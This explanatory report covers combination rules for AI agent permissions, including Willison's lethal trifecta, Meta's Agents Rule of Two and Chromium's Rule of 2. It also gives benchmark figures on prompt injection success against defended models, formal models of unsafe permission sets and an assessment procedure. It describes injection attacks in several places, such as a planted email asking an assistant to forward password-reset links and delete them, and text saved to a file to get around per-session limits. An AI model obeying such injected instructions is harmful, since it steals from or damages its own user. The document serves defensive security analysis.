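# Dangerous combinations of permissions in AI agents

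## What the combination rules say and where they come from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command. The model writes a request for a tool call, the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the model's context window (the text the model is working from at that moment), and this repeats until the task ends. An agent's permissions are everything it is technically able to read, send, change or run, whether or not anyone intended it to. If someone installs an assistant to summarise mail and the mail connector includes a send function, the assistant has permission to send mail.

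Security engineers have long advised giving a program only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. A combination rule instead restricts which permissions a program may hold together, even though each may be harmless alone. Two such rules for agents have become well known since 2025: the "lethal trifecta" from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, and the "Agents Rule of Two" from Meta. Both respond to prompt injection, a weakness of language models.

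### Prompt injection

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email addressed to Simon's AI assistant. The sender claims that Simon wants his password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox. When Simon asks for a summary of his morning mail, the mail tool returns the text of every new message, and the program places it in the context window next to his request. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text), and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which sentences came from Simon. The model may therefore follow the sender's instructions. The attacker could then request a password reset on one of Simon's accounts and receive the link, and the assistant would delete the email from Simon's inbox.

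Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model should treat as material to work on but instead obeys as an instruction. Willison and others coined the term in 2022. He chose it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where someone directly tricks a model into producing output that its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to think the harm is embarrassment to the vendor and conclude that the problem is not theirs, but the usual victim of an injection is the agent's own user.

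By June 2025 Willison had listed reports of such attacks on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the models remained vulnerable. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy for users to combine tools from several makers, but those users have no vendor to close that route for them.

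### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison's trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker, which security specialists call exfiltration. Willison counts as exposure any mechanism by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model. He counts as external communication any tool that can request a web address, load an image or show the user a link to click, since each of these can pass information to whoever runs the server at the other end. He advises people who mix tools to avoid the combination entirely.

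Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design limit for developers. It applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". For as long as that remains out of reach, an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session:

- Property A, untrusted input: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs". An agent has it if an attacker could have written something that the agent reads.
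- Property B, sensitive access: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- Property C, outward effect: "An agent can change state or communicate externally". To change state is to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or an account balance.

Property C covers two different powers that Meta does not separate. This report calls them C-send (the agent can send information out) and C-change (the agent can alter something). The lethal trifecta combines A, B and C-send.

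The largest difference between the rules is that Meta's includes C-change. The trifecta does not cover an injected instruction that deletes a company's records, because no data is stolen. Meta's rule does cover it if the agent also has A and B. Meta's property B is also broader, since it includes sensitive systems as well as private data.

Meta also applies its limit per session, meaning one continuous run of an agent with one context window. A new session starts with an empty window, so the attacker's text is gone unless something carried it over. Meta lets an agent swap one property for another mid-session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

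Meta allows an agent to have all three properties at once when a task needs them, but the agent must not run autonomously and must be supervised, at a minimum through "human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation". Willison's formulation makes no exception for supervised agents.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, nonetheless welcomed Meta's newer rule. He conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and wrote that adding the ability to change state neatly solved this. He later qualified that judgement, because an agent that combines untrusted input with the ability to change state can do harm even without access to sensitive systems or private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists several dangers that remain when an agent stays within the limit, including plain mistakes and users who confirm warnings without reading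 them.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta says it modeled its rule on Willison's trifecta and an older policy from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser. Willison did not base the trifecta on that policy. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) reports that a reader pointed out the similarity to him two months after his post on the trifecta, and he dates the Chromium text to 2019.

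Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. An unsafe language is one without memory safety, such as C or C++, in which a bug can let a carefully built input overwrite memory and take control of the program. High privilege means that the program can do most of what its user can do. For example, PNG is a complicated image format, anyone on the internet can supply a file, and the standard C decoder has had memory bugs. If that decoder runs with the user's full rights, an attacker could use a malicious picture to take over the user's accounts. A programmer can prevent this by rewriting the decoder in a memory-safe language, by running it in a sandbox (a process stripped of most rights), or by accepting only files whose origin the browser can prove cryptographically.

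The Chrome security team generally refuses new code that has all three features. It based this rule on bug data from March 2019, when only about 5 of 130 public critical-severity bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. The team admits that older parts of Chromium break the rule, and it prioritizes preventing new violations while it works through the existing ones.

Meta's rule corresponds to Chromium's less closely than the shared name suggests. Untrustworthy input means much the same in both, and Chromium's high privilege roughly covers Meta's B and C together. But no property in Meta's list matches the unsafe language. The nearest counterpart is the language model itself, which every agent contains and which hostile input can take over. A Chrome programmer can replace C++ with Rust and keep the other two features, but agent developers have had no safe kind of model to switch to,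 so they can only limit input or privilege. The "until" in Meta's rule allows for such a model being developed later.

### The evidence of October 2025

Both rules are based on the premise that nobody can yet reliably block prompt injection. Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, arguing that 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying different attacks until one gets through.

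The most thorough support for the premise comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared three weeks before Meta's rule. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking, most of which had reported attack success near zero. The team objected that the defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against generic automated attacks that took no account of the defence. It instead assumed an attacker who knows the defence's design, has plenty of computing power, and revises each attempt based on the result of the last. The team automated the revision in three ways, by following gradients inside the model, by reinforcement learning, and by a search in which a language model mutates promising attacks. It also ran an online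 contest with over 500 human participants.

The defences came in four groups. Some rely on prompting, with the developer marking off the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Two defences of this type let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Others train the model on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attack. A third group places a separate filter before or after the model. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The remaining two defences run a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. Against one of them, MELON, the adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the check and 95% with it.

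The human contestants beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared them directly with the automated search on a subset of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of those cases, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages do not predict losses in real use, because the automated attackers got feedback, sometimes including a filter's confidence score, that a stranger sending an email would lack. Nor do they rank the defences, because the team tested each one on its own benchmark. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters stop unsophisticated attacks and are worth having for that reason. But the study undermines the practice of taking a low score on a fixed test as proof of safety. None of the 12 defences works by taking a permission away, so the results do not count against the combination rules, and Willison read them as a strong case for Meta's.

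### Injection rates in 2026

Models have improved a good deal since then. Shortly after Meta published its rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%, while some rival models reached 92%. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem". Results for its next model, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied greatly by setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

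The figures Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 are far lower. They appear in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) and come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark builds on a public attack competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with staff from several AI companies and from the British and American government AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others as their makers offer them to the public.

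Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who could refine their attempts. The table shows the results for four Claude models, all with extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it acts). The first column of figures gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on the benchmark, and the other columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
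|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |

Auto mode, in the last column, puts two safeguards around the model. One inspects what tools return, and the other blocks dangerous-looking tool calls before they run. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from that result.

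These results still warrant caution, because a good score in one setting is poor evidence about another. Mythos 5 does well on the benchmark and in coding, but almost a third of attempts against it succeed in a browser. The share of attempts that succeed also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In coding, where the attacker had 200 tries per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios, and in 4 of 40 with the input probes switched on. Anthropic had optimised that attacker against earlier models and then transferred it to the new one, which is a weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend. The zeros are for Anthropic's own products, so the columns to the left are more relevant to a developer who connects the model to his own tools without safeguards.

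The risk also grows with the number of agents that read an attack. On the benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against the strongest GPT-5.6 variant. If those rates carried over to real use, an attacker who planted one text where 10,000 agents would read it could expect about 20 successes against Opus 5 or 310 against the GPT-5.6 variant. The rates probably overstate the danger, since the benchmark consists of attacks already known to work well, but an attacker on the open web can reach more agents with almost no extra effort.

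Evidence from outside Anthropic is thin. Willison (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent with auto mode on. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), no successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. An Anthropic engineer remarked that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this but asks for independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode would stop a third-party software package whose instructions include an ordinary-looking set-up command that downloads malicious code.

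The same announcement included a trial that bears on Meta's exception for supervised agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with the coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Attacks on finished products continued. In July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, used a web page with planted instructions to get Claude's chat product to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. In June OpenAI had introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits C-send for users at elevated risk by restricting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the mode does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined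 attacker.

### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published a survey of attempts at prompt injection on the web, a separate matter from how often such attempts would succeed. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most raw hits were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge whether each hit was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. The remaining hits were largely pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data and some to delete files. These were mostly crude, and the researchers saw few signs that attackers had adopted the advanced methods in the research literature. Google gave no total but reported that the malicious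 category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did a similar academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. According to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), they started from 3,963 known phrases and call their count a lower bound, because the method misses disguised and non-English injections and the archive holds little from behind login pages. Neither survey covers private email, the setting of Willison's example.

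Large thefts have been rare so far, but few skilled attackers seem to have tried, so we can't infer much about how strong the defences are. Google's researchers expect attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who captures them and automation has made attacks cheaper.

### Whether the "until" has been reached

Meta attached no number to "reliably", so the answer depends on the standard used. For Willison, even 99% fails, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. No bare model in the 2026 results meets that standard. Chromium's standard points in the same direction. It treats a memory-safe language as safe because the language's design excludes a class of bug, which is a different kind of assurance from a low success rate against a set of test attacks. People who work on the problem don't describe it as solved either. Gavish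 (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's security team that injection is not something one solves and moves on from. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, grants that models have become much better at blocking specific attacks but holds that prevention is impossible in the general case.

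The premise therefore still held for agents in general in the summer of 2026, though less strongly than when Meta wrote it down. It is weakest for Anthropic's products with auto mode on, where almost no attacks worked in the published tests. Anthropic ran or paid for those tests, and it was still preparing its public bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the model directly, when the system card appeared. If attackers who know how auto mode works and can adapt to it over many attempts also fail, there will be a serious argument for exempting those products from the rule. That argument would not extend to agents on other models, because the same benchmark puts one current model at 2.0% and another at 43.9%.

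## Why the risk of combined permissions is not the sum of the parts

An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email can't leak private data if it can't read any or has no way to send it out. Whether following those instructions leads to data theft therefore depends on the assistant's other permissions.

### Additive risk and the interaction term

Let R stand for the loss that an agent's owner should expect in a year. R(AB) is the expected loss if the agent has untrusted input and sensitive access but no outward effect, R(ABC) is the loss with all three properties, and R(none) is the loss with none of them. Risk is additive if each property adds the same amount regardless of what else the agent has:

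R(ABC) − R(none) = [R(A) − R(none)] + [R(B) − R(none)] + [R(C) − R(none)]

If this held, a reviewer could assess each permission alone and add up the results, and nobody would need a combination rule.

The simplest departure from additivity involves two properties. The amount that A and B add together, beyond what they add separately, is R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(none). For an agent that also has C, the same quantity is R(ABC) − R(AC) − R(BC) + R(C). Subtracting the former from the latter gives the three-way interaction term:

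R(ABC) − R(AB) − R(AC) − R(BC) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(none)

This is the part of the loss that single properties and pairs cannot account for.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a mail assistant has A, B and C-send. In this invented example, it reads 50 malicious messages a year and has a 2% chance of obeying each one, and each resulting theft costs its owner $20,000. The owner should expect, on average, one theft (50 × 0.02) and a $20,000 loss per year. If the messages succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

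Without A, the assistant never reads the malicious messages. Without B, it has no private data to leak, and without C-send, it cannot send any out. Removing any one of the three permissions therefore reduces both the expected loss and the chance of theft to zero. Seven of the eight terms in the formula are zero, so the interaction term is the full $20,000. A reviewer who tested the permissions one at a time or in pairs would measure no loss.

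Some losses require only two of the three permissions. Suppose the assistant also sometimes attaches a private file to a message for the wrong person, with no attacker involved, and this costs $1,000 a year. The mistake requires B and C-send but not A. R(BC) is now $1,000 and R(ABC) is $21,000, while the three-way term is still $20,000. Removing B or C-send would prevent both the thefts and the mistakes, but removing A would prevent only the thefts.

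The example also shows a weakness of any yes-or-no rule. The Rule of Two separates agents that can suffer this kind of theft from agents that cannot, but it does not rank the agents that can. If the owner switches to a model that obeys one tenth as often, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and the chance of a theft to about 10%. If attackers instead send 500 messages to the original assistant, the expected loss rises to $200,000. In both cases the assistant still has all three properties, so it breaks the rule exactly as before.

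This is a real drawback now that models differ so much in how often they obey injected text, but it is worth accepting because nobody knows the true values of the first two numbers for a working agent. Attackers also partly control the number of malicious messages, and they will send more once they learn that an agent has access to something worth stealing. A developer can determine an agent's permissions much more easily than either number.

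### When permissions add less than their sum

Permissions can also overlap. Suppose the assistant has two forms of C-send, sending mail and loading images from any web address. With A and B in place, either route alone exposes the owner to the full $20,000 loss. Having both exposes the owner to about the same loss, since a thief needs only one way out. An owner who disables mail sending but leaves image loading on therefore gains almost nothing, even though mail sending would be dangerous if it were the only route.

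A developer therefore can't judge how much removing a permission would reduce the risk without knowing which other permissions could take its place. That requires a list of every combination that leads to the harm.

### Spera's model of joint dependencies

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) sets out a formal method for finding such combinations. Cosimo Spera works at Minerva CQ, a California company, and has a provisional patent on the method, so he has a commercial interest in it. His model uses no probabilities and computes which capabilities a system can reach from the ones it starts with.

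The model is a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary directed graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. An arrow in a directed hypergraph can start from several capabilities, and it applies only if the system has all of them. Spera's running example is a system that books a trip to Paris. It can find the best price only if it has the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

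The set of everything a system can reach is its closure. A program computes it as follows:

1. Start with the capabilities that the system has.
2. Find every arrow whose starting capabilities are all in the set, and add the capabilities that it leads to.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The Paris system starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the traveller's profile. Understanding the request gives it flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together give it price optimisation. Price optimisation leads to hotel booking and, together with the visa check, to flight booking. After five rounds the system has all 12 capabilities in the example, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. The program that computes this counts how many starting capabilities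 are still missing for each arrow and lowers the count as they arrive, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the hypergraph.

The modeller marks some capabilities as forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them. For the mail assistant, the modeller would mark data theft as forbidden and draw one arrow to it from A, B and C-send.

Spera's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe when combined. He proves this with an example of three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden and the only arrow to it requires both u1 and u2. An agent with only u1 or only u2 cannot reach f, so each is safe, but together they can. This could not happen in an ordinary graph, where every path to f starts from a single capability, so whichever agent had that capability would already have been unsafe alone.

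Spera describes the counterexample as "intentionally minimal". He acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. He claims the application to AI agents as his own contribution. The theorem proves that checking components separately cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it gives no estimate of how often a system that passes such checks will be dangerous.

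Two new connectors may each be safe to add to an agent as it stands but unsafe together. If two reviewers approve them separately on the same afternoon, neither will see the problem. Someone therefore has to recompute the closure for the full set of permissions after each addition.

### Minimal unsafe sets

In Spera's model, adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so an unsafe set stays unsafe whatever is added to it. A list of minimal unsafe sets therefore defines the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each set on the list allows the forbidden result, but would no longer do so if any one of its members were removed. An agent is unsafe exactly when its permissions include every member of at least one of these sets. The same test applies to a group of agents if their permissions are pooled, though pooling overstates the danger when the agents cannot influence each other.

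For data theft, the list includes the set {A, B, C-send}. When tools are listed individually, the assistant with two ways to send data out has two minimal unsafe sets, one with mail sending and one with image loading. To make the assistant safe, a developer must remove at least one member of each set. Cutting off all private data breaks both sets, but disabling mail sending breaks only one.

The list also depends on which harms the modeller forbids. If these include the destruction of records as well as theft, the list may have to include {A, C-change}, the pair that worried Willison. The Rule of Two permits that pair, so its limit of two out of three properties is adequate only for harms that require all three.

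A program can easily test whether a given set belongs on the list of minimal unsafe sets. It computes the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each member left out in turn. Spera states that this test is computationally hard in general, but his own definition requires only these few computations. Compiling the complete list can be much harder because the list can be very long. If a harm takes ten steps, and either of two tools can perform each step, there are 1,024 minimal unsafe sets of ten tools.

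A more serious limitation is that someone has to write down the arrows. If the modeller does not know that loading an image can carry data out, the program will report that an agent with that tool is safe. The model also assumes that a system keeps every capability it gains. It cannot directly represent an agent that gives up a permission halfway through a session or needs a person's approval for certain actions, so the modeller has to use a different starting set or different arrows.

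The follow-up paper *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the model into Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. The arrow to data theft becomes the rule "if the system has A, B and C-send, then it can steal data". The translation does not change which sets are unsafe, but it lets existing database methods update the results when a tool changes, whereas the original method starts over.

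### How often tools depend on each other

Spera also examined 900 trajectories (recorded runs of tool calls) from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, he found at least one joint dependency, a step that needed several others at once. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, a collection of agent runs across many kinds of software interface, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into tool calls.

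These are ordinary dependencies between tools, such as a booking that requires both a price and a visa check. The result suggests that a graph whose arrows each start from a single point would misrepresent a large share of agent tasks. It does not show that 42.6% of tasks or agents contain a dangerous combination. Finding that share would require measuring real combinations of tools and skills.

The percentage is also provisional. TaskBench labels its dependencies, but Spera used a program to infer those in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well with each other, but this doesn't show that the program agrees with them. Spera concedes that the program may systematically count too many dependencies or too few. He planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks, but his paper lists those results as pending. The Datalog paper uses the same 900 trajectories,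 so it adds no independent evidence.

### Separation of duty

Long before computers, banks and armies restricted combinations of powers to prevent fraud and fatal errors. Under this principle, called separation of duty or the two-man rule, no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, trace its first appearance in the computer security literature to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. That paper credits Roger Needham with the observation that a lock that requires two keys is more robust than a lock that requires one, because no single accident or deception is enough to open it.

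Buying goods is the standard example. It involves ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, confirming the delivery and authorising payment. Each of these powers is fairly harmless if it is the only one a clerk has. A clerk with all four could order goods from a company he owns, confirm a delivery that never came and pay himself.

Many organisations implement the principle through role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as cashier or accountant, and assigns people to those roles. The American standard for such systems, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), defines a constraint as a set of roles and a number n, where nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. For example, a company with four purchasing roles could set n to three, so that nobody may hold more than two of them.

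The standard has a static version of the constraint, which limits the roles an administrator may assign to a person, and a dynamic version, which limits the roles a person may have active at the same time in a session. Under the dynamic version, someone may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but must drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before approving corrections to it as supervisor.

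Meta's Agents Rule of Two has the dynamic form: it applies the constraint ({A, B, C}, 3) per session, with properties in place of roles. Meta lets an agent swap properties mid-session, much as the cashier changes roles. The cashier's work is complete once the drawer is closed, but an agent that loses its web browser or its access to private data still has what it read in its context window. Removing a tool is therefore enough to take away C, while an agent that has already read untrusted or private material keeps A or B until its context window is cleared.

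Li and colleagues show that a rule based on a count can be written as a list of forbidden sets. Forbidding any three of four roles, for example, is the same as forbidding each of the four possible sets of three. For Meta's rule, the list has only one entry, {A, B, C}. If C is split into C-send and C-change, the list needs two entries, {A, B, C-send} and {A, B, C-change}, to forbid the same agents. A rule that instead forbade any three of the four resulting properties would also forbid an agent with B, C-send and C-change, even if it never reads anything from outsiders.

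They also argue that a limit per session does not enforce separation of duty at all. A person can activate one role, do half of a sensitive task, log out, and log in again with the other role to finish it. Even a ban on holding two permissions at once can fail, because a person can hold them one after the other. In their example, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to authorise payments, and then pays for his own order. An agent can get around a limit per session in the same way if it saves an attacker's text to a file in one session and reads the file in the next, when it has access to private data and can send mail. The developer can prevent this by treating the saved file as untrusted input.

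Li and colleagues trace such failures to a confusion between an objective and the mechanism meant to achieve it. "No one person can both order and pay" is an objective, and a ban on holding two particular roles is a mechanism. If an administrator later adds the payment permission to the ordering role, anyone with that role can both order and pay without breaking the ban. The Rule of Two is also a mechanism, and its objective is to prevent an outsider's text from causing serious harm. Li and colleagues prove that a program can quickly check whether people's roles satisfy a set of constraints. Checking whether the constraints achieve the objective is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case, even for simple pairwise bans. This result does not automatically apply to agents, but anyone who certifies an agent also has to check both whether it satisfies the rule, which is the easier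 task because it only requires counting the agent's properties, and whether satisfying the rule prevents the harm.

The analogy is weakest when a developer splits the properties between two agents. According to ANSI, organisations make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. Two copies of the same language model don't differ in either way, and text that deceives one may well deceive the other. If the first copy can pass that text to the second, splitting the properties between them offers much less protection than splitting tasks between two employees.

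### Kirin and Android apps

The closest precedent for rules on combinations of permissions in software comes from mobile phones. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, a security service for Google's Android. Each Android app came with a list of the permissions it requested. Kirin compared that list with a set of rules before installation and could reject the app without examining its code.

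Almost all of the nine rules concerned combinations. One forbade an app from having access to the phone's state, the microphone and the internet together, because it could then record calls and send them to someone. Another covered precise location, internet access and the ability to start when the phone starts, which together would let an app track the user. A third covered receiving and writing text messages, which would let an app tamper with incoming messages. In Spera's terms, the researchers had written a short list of minimal unsafe sets by hand, working backwards from the harms they wanted to prevent.

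When tested on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store, Kirin's rules flagged ten. Five had dangerous functions, and users should install them only with extreme caution. The other five asked for dangerous combinations of permissions but, judging by their descriptions, had a reasonable need for them. About half of the alarms were therefore false, though they affected fewer than 2% of the apps. A sample of popular apps is a poor measure of how much malicious software the rules would let through.

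The low number of false alarms is encouraging for combination rules, but may not carry over to agents. Kirin's rules named specific permissions that few apps requested together. Properties A, B and C are far broader, so an ordinary assistant that reads and answers its owner's mail has all three.

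## Deciding which of the three properties an agent has

An assistant that reads and answers mail is easy to classify. Most agents are harder, because their permissions come from tools by different makers, the accounts those tools log in to, and the program that shows the user the answers. Often nobody has a complete list of these permissions, so an assessor has to make one before counting the agent's properties.

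### The procedure

1. List each function of each tool, each data source, each credential (a password, token or key with which a tool logs in) and each output channel, including the screen on which the user reads the answers.
2. Mark each entry A, B, C-send or C-change. An entry may have several marks or none. If the assessor can't tell whether a mark applies, he gives it until someone shows that it doesn't.
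3. Record the evidence for each mark, and for each decision not to give one, along with the agent's version and settings.
4. Conclude that the agent has a property if at least one entry has that mark.

The last step makes it much easier to prove that a property is present than that it is absent. One well-documented entry is enough to show that an agent has C-send. To show that it lacks C-send, the assessor must rule it out for every entry and be sure that the list is complete, because a forgotten entry can only make the agent look safer than it is.

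MCP-scan, a scanner from the security firm Snyk, had such a gap. It examined only the MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol) that a user had installed. It would therefore have missed an attack on the code editor Cursor that combined hostile text in Jira, a system for tracking work tickets, with Cursor's built-in tools. Snyk has since added an option to scan these tools too.

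In TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, the analyst John Burke suggests asking how much access a company's agents have to its core software, data, infrastructure and the internet, and how much access outsiders have to its systems, including the agents. He considers it a significant risk in itself if the company can't answer confidently.

The first step uses functions because whole products are too coarse a unit. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They looked for tools that take in outside content, reach private data or send data over a network, which is close to A, B and C-send. They judged that 8.7% of the tools could be used in an attack that chains these abilities. The figure for servers was 27.2%, because a server counts if it has even one such tool. An assessor who lists servers will therefore mark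 a much larger share of entries than one who lists tools, and won't know which function to switch off.

### Evidence for a mark

The weakest evidence is a tool's description of itself. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions do not match their code, and advises application developers not to trust such descriptions by default. Reading the code is better, and running the tool to see what it does is better still. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an agent, records the strength of the evidence separately from the rating, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. An assessor can record the evidence behind each mark in the same way, so that a reader can tell "no C-send, according to the manual" from "no C-send, after an outside test".

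The protocol has optional labels that a tool's maker can use to declare, for example, that the tool only reads or that it can destroy something. These labels would save an assessor a lot of work if makers filled them in properly. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. The label for destructiveness was set on 65.8% of them, but it has no meaning on a tool also labelled read-only, as most of these were. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveness label that applied, and 3.1% were labelled as destructive. Nobody called the tools to check whether the labels were accurate. Meta hopes that tools will one day have similar labels for the Rule of Two properties, and the census suggests that those will need checking too.

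An agent's properties also depend on its settings. The coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of whether software prompts for confirmation before a destructive tool runs, instructs coders to judge each tool by its default configuration. This is sensible for a product that thousands of people will install without changing the settings. For an agent already in use at a company, the assessor should judge the current settings and reassess the agent when they change.

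It is safer to mark what an agent could do without its approval steps, and to list those steps in a separate column. Meta describes a travel assistant as having only A and B because a person confirms every booking and payment. Another assessor could reasonably say that this agent has all three properties and is supervised. Both descriptions comply with Meta's rule, but only the second shows what happens if someone turns the confirmations off.

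### Property A: untrusted input

A source has property A if someone not entitled to give the agent orders can put content into it that the model will read, even if nearly everyone who writes there is honest. Public web pages, incoming mail and customer reviews clearly have the property, while a price list that only the owner can edit clearly does not. A feed that can deliver only a number also lacks it, even if a stranger picks the number, because a number cannot contain an instruction.

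The source doesn't have to contain text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that hide instructions in images and audio, and others that arrive through calendar invitations. Some attackers use characters that the model reads but the screen doesn't display. An assessor therefore can't conclude from a normal-looking sample that a source is safe.

Mail from colleagues is hard to classify. Meta suggests that a mail assistant could lose property A by processing only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. That works if the program checks the sender before the model sees the message, and if the check is hard to fool. But a trustworthy colleague may forward a stranger's message or quote one in a reply, and an attacker who has taken over the colleague's account will pass the check. A practitioner commenting on Meta's post raised the more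 basic problem that spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. Mail from colleagues should still count toward property A unless the filter also removes forwarded and quoted material, and even then the assessor should note the risk of a stolen account.

For an internal wiki, the assessor should ask how text gets into it. If only employees write in it, and the company is willing to let any employee instruct the agent, the wiki can be left unmarked. But many internal systems also take in text automatically. For example, a form on the public website may add entries to a customer database, and a ticket system may turn customers' emails into tickets. Meta's approach for an internal coding agent is to filter every source by the recorded author of the material. The same practitioner doubted that this would work for code, since most commits (recorded changes to a program) aren't cryptographically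 signed, and anyone can enter another person's name as the author of an unsigned commit.

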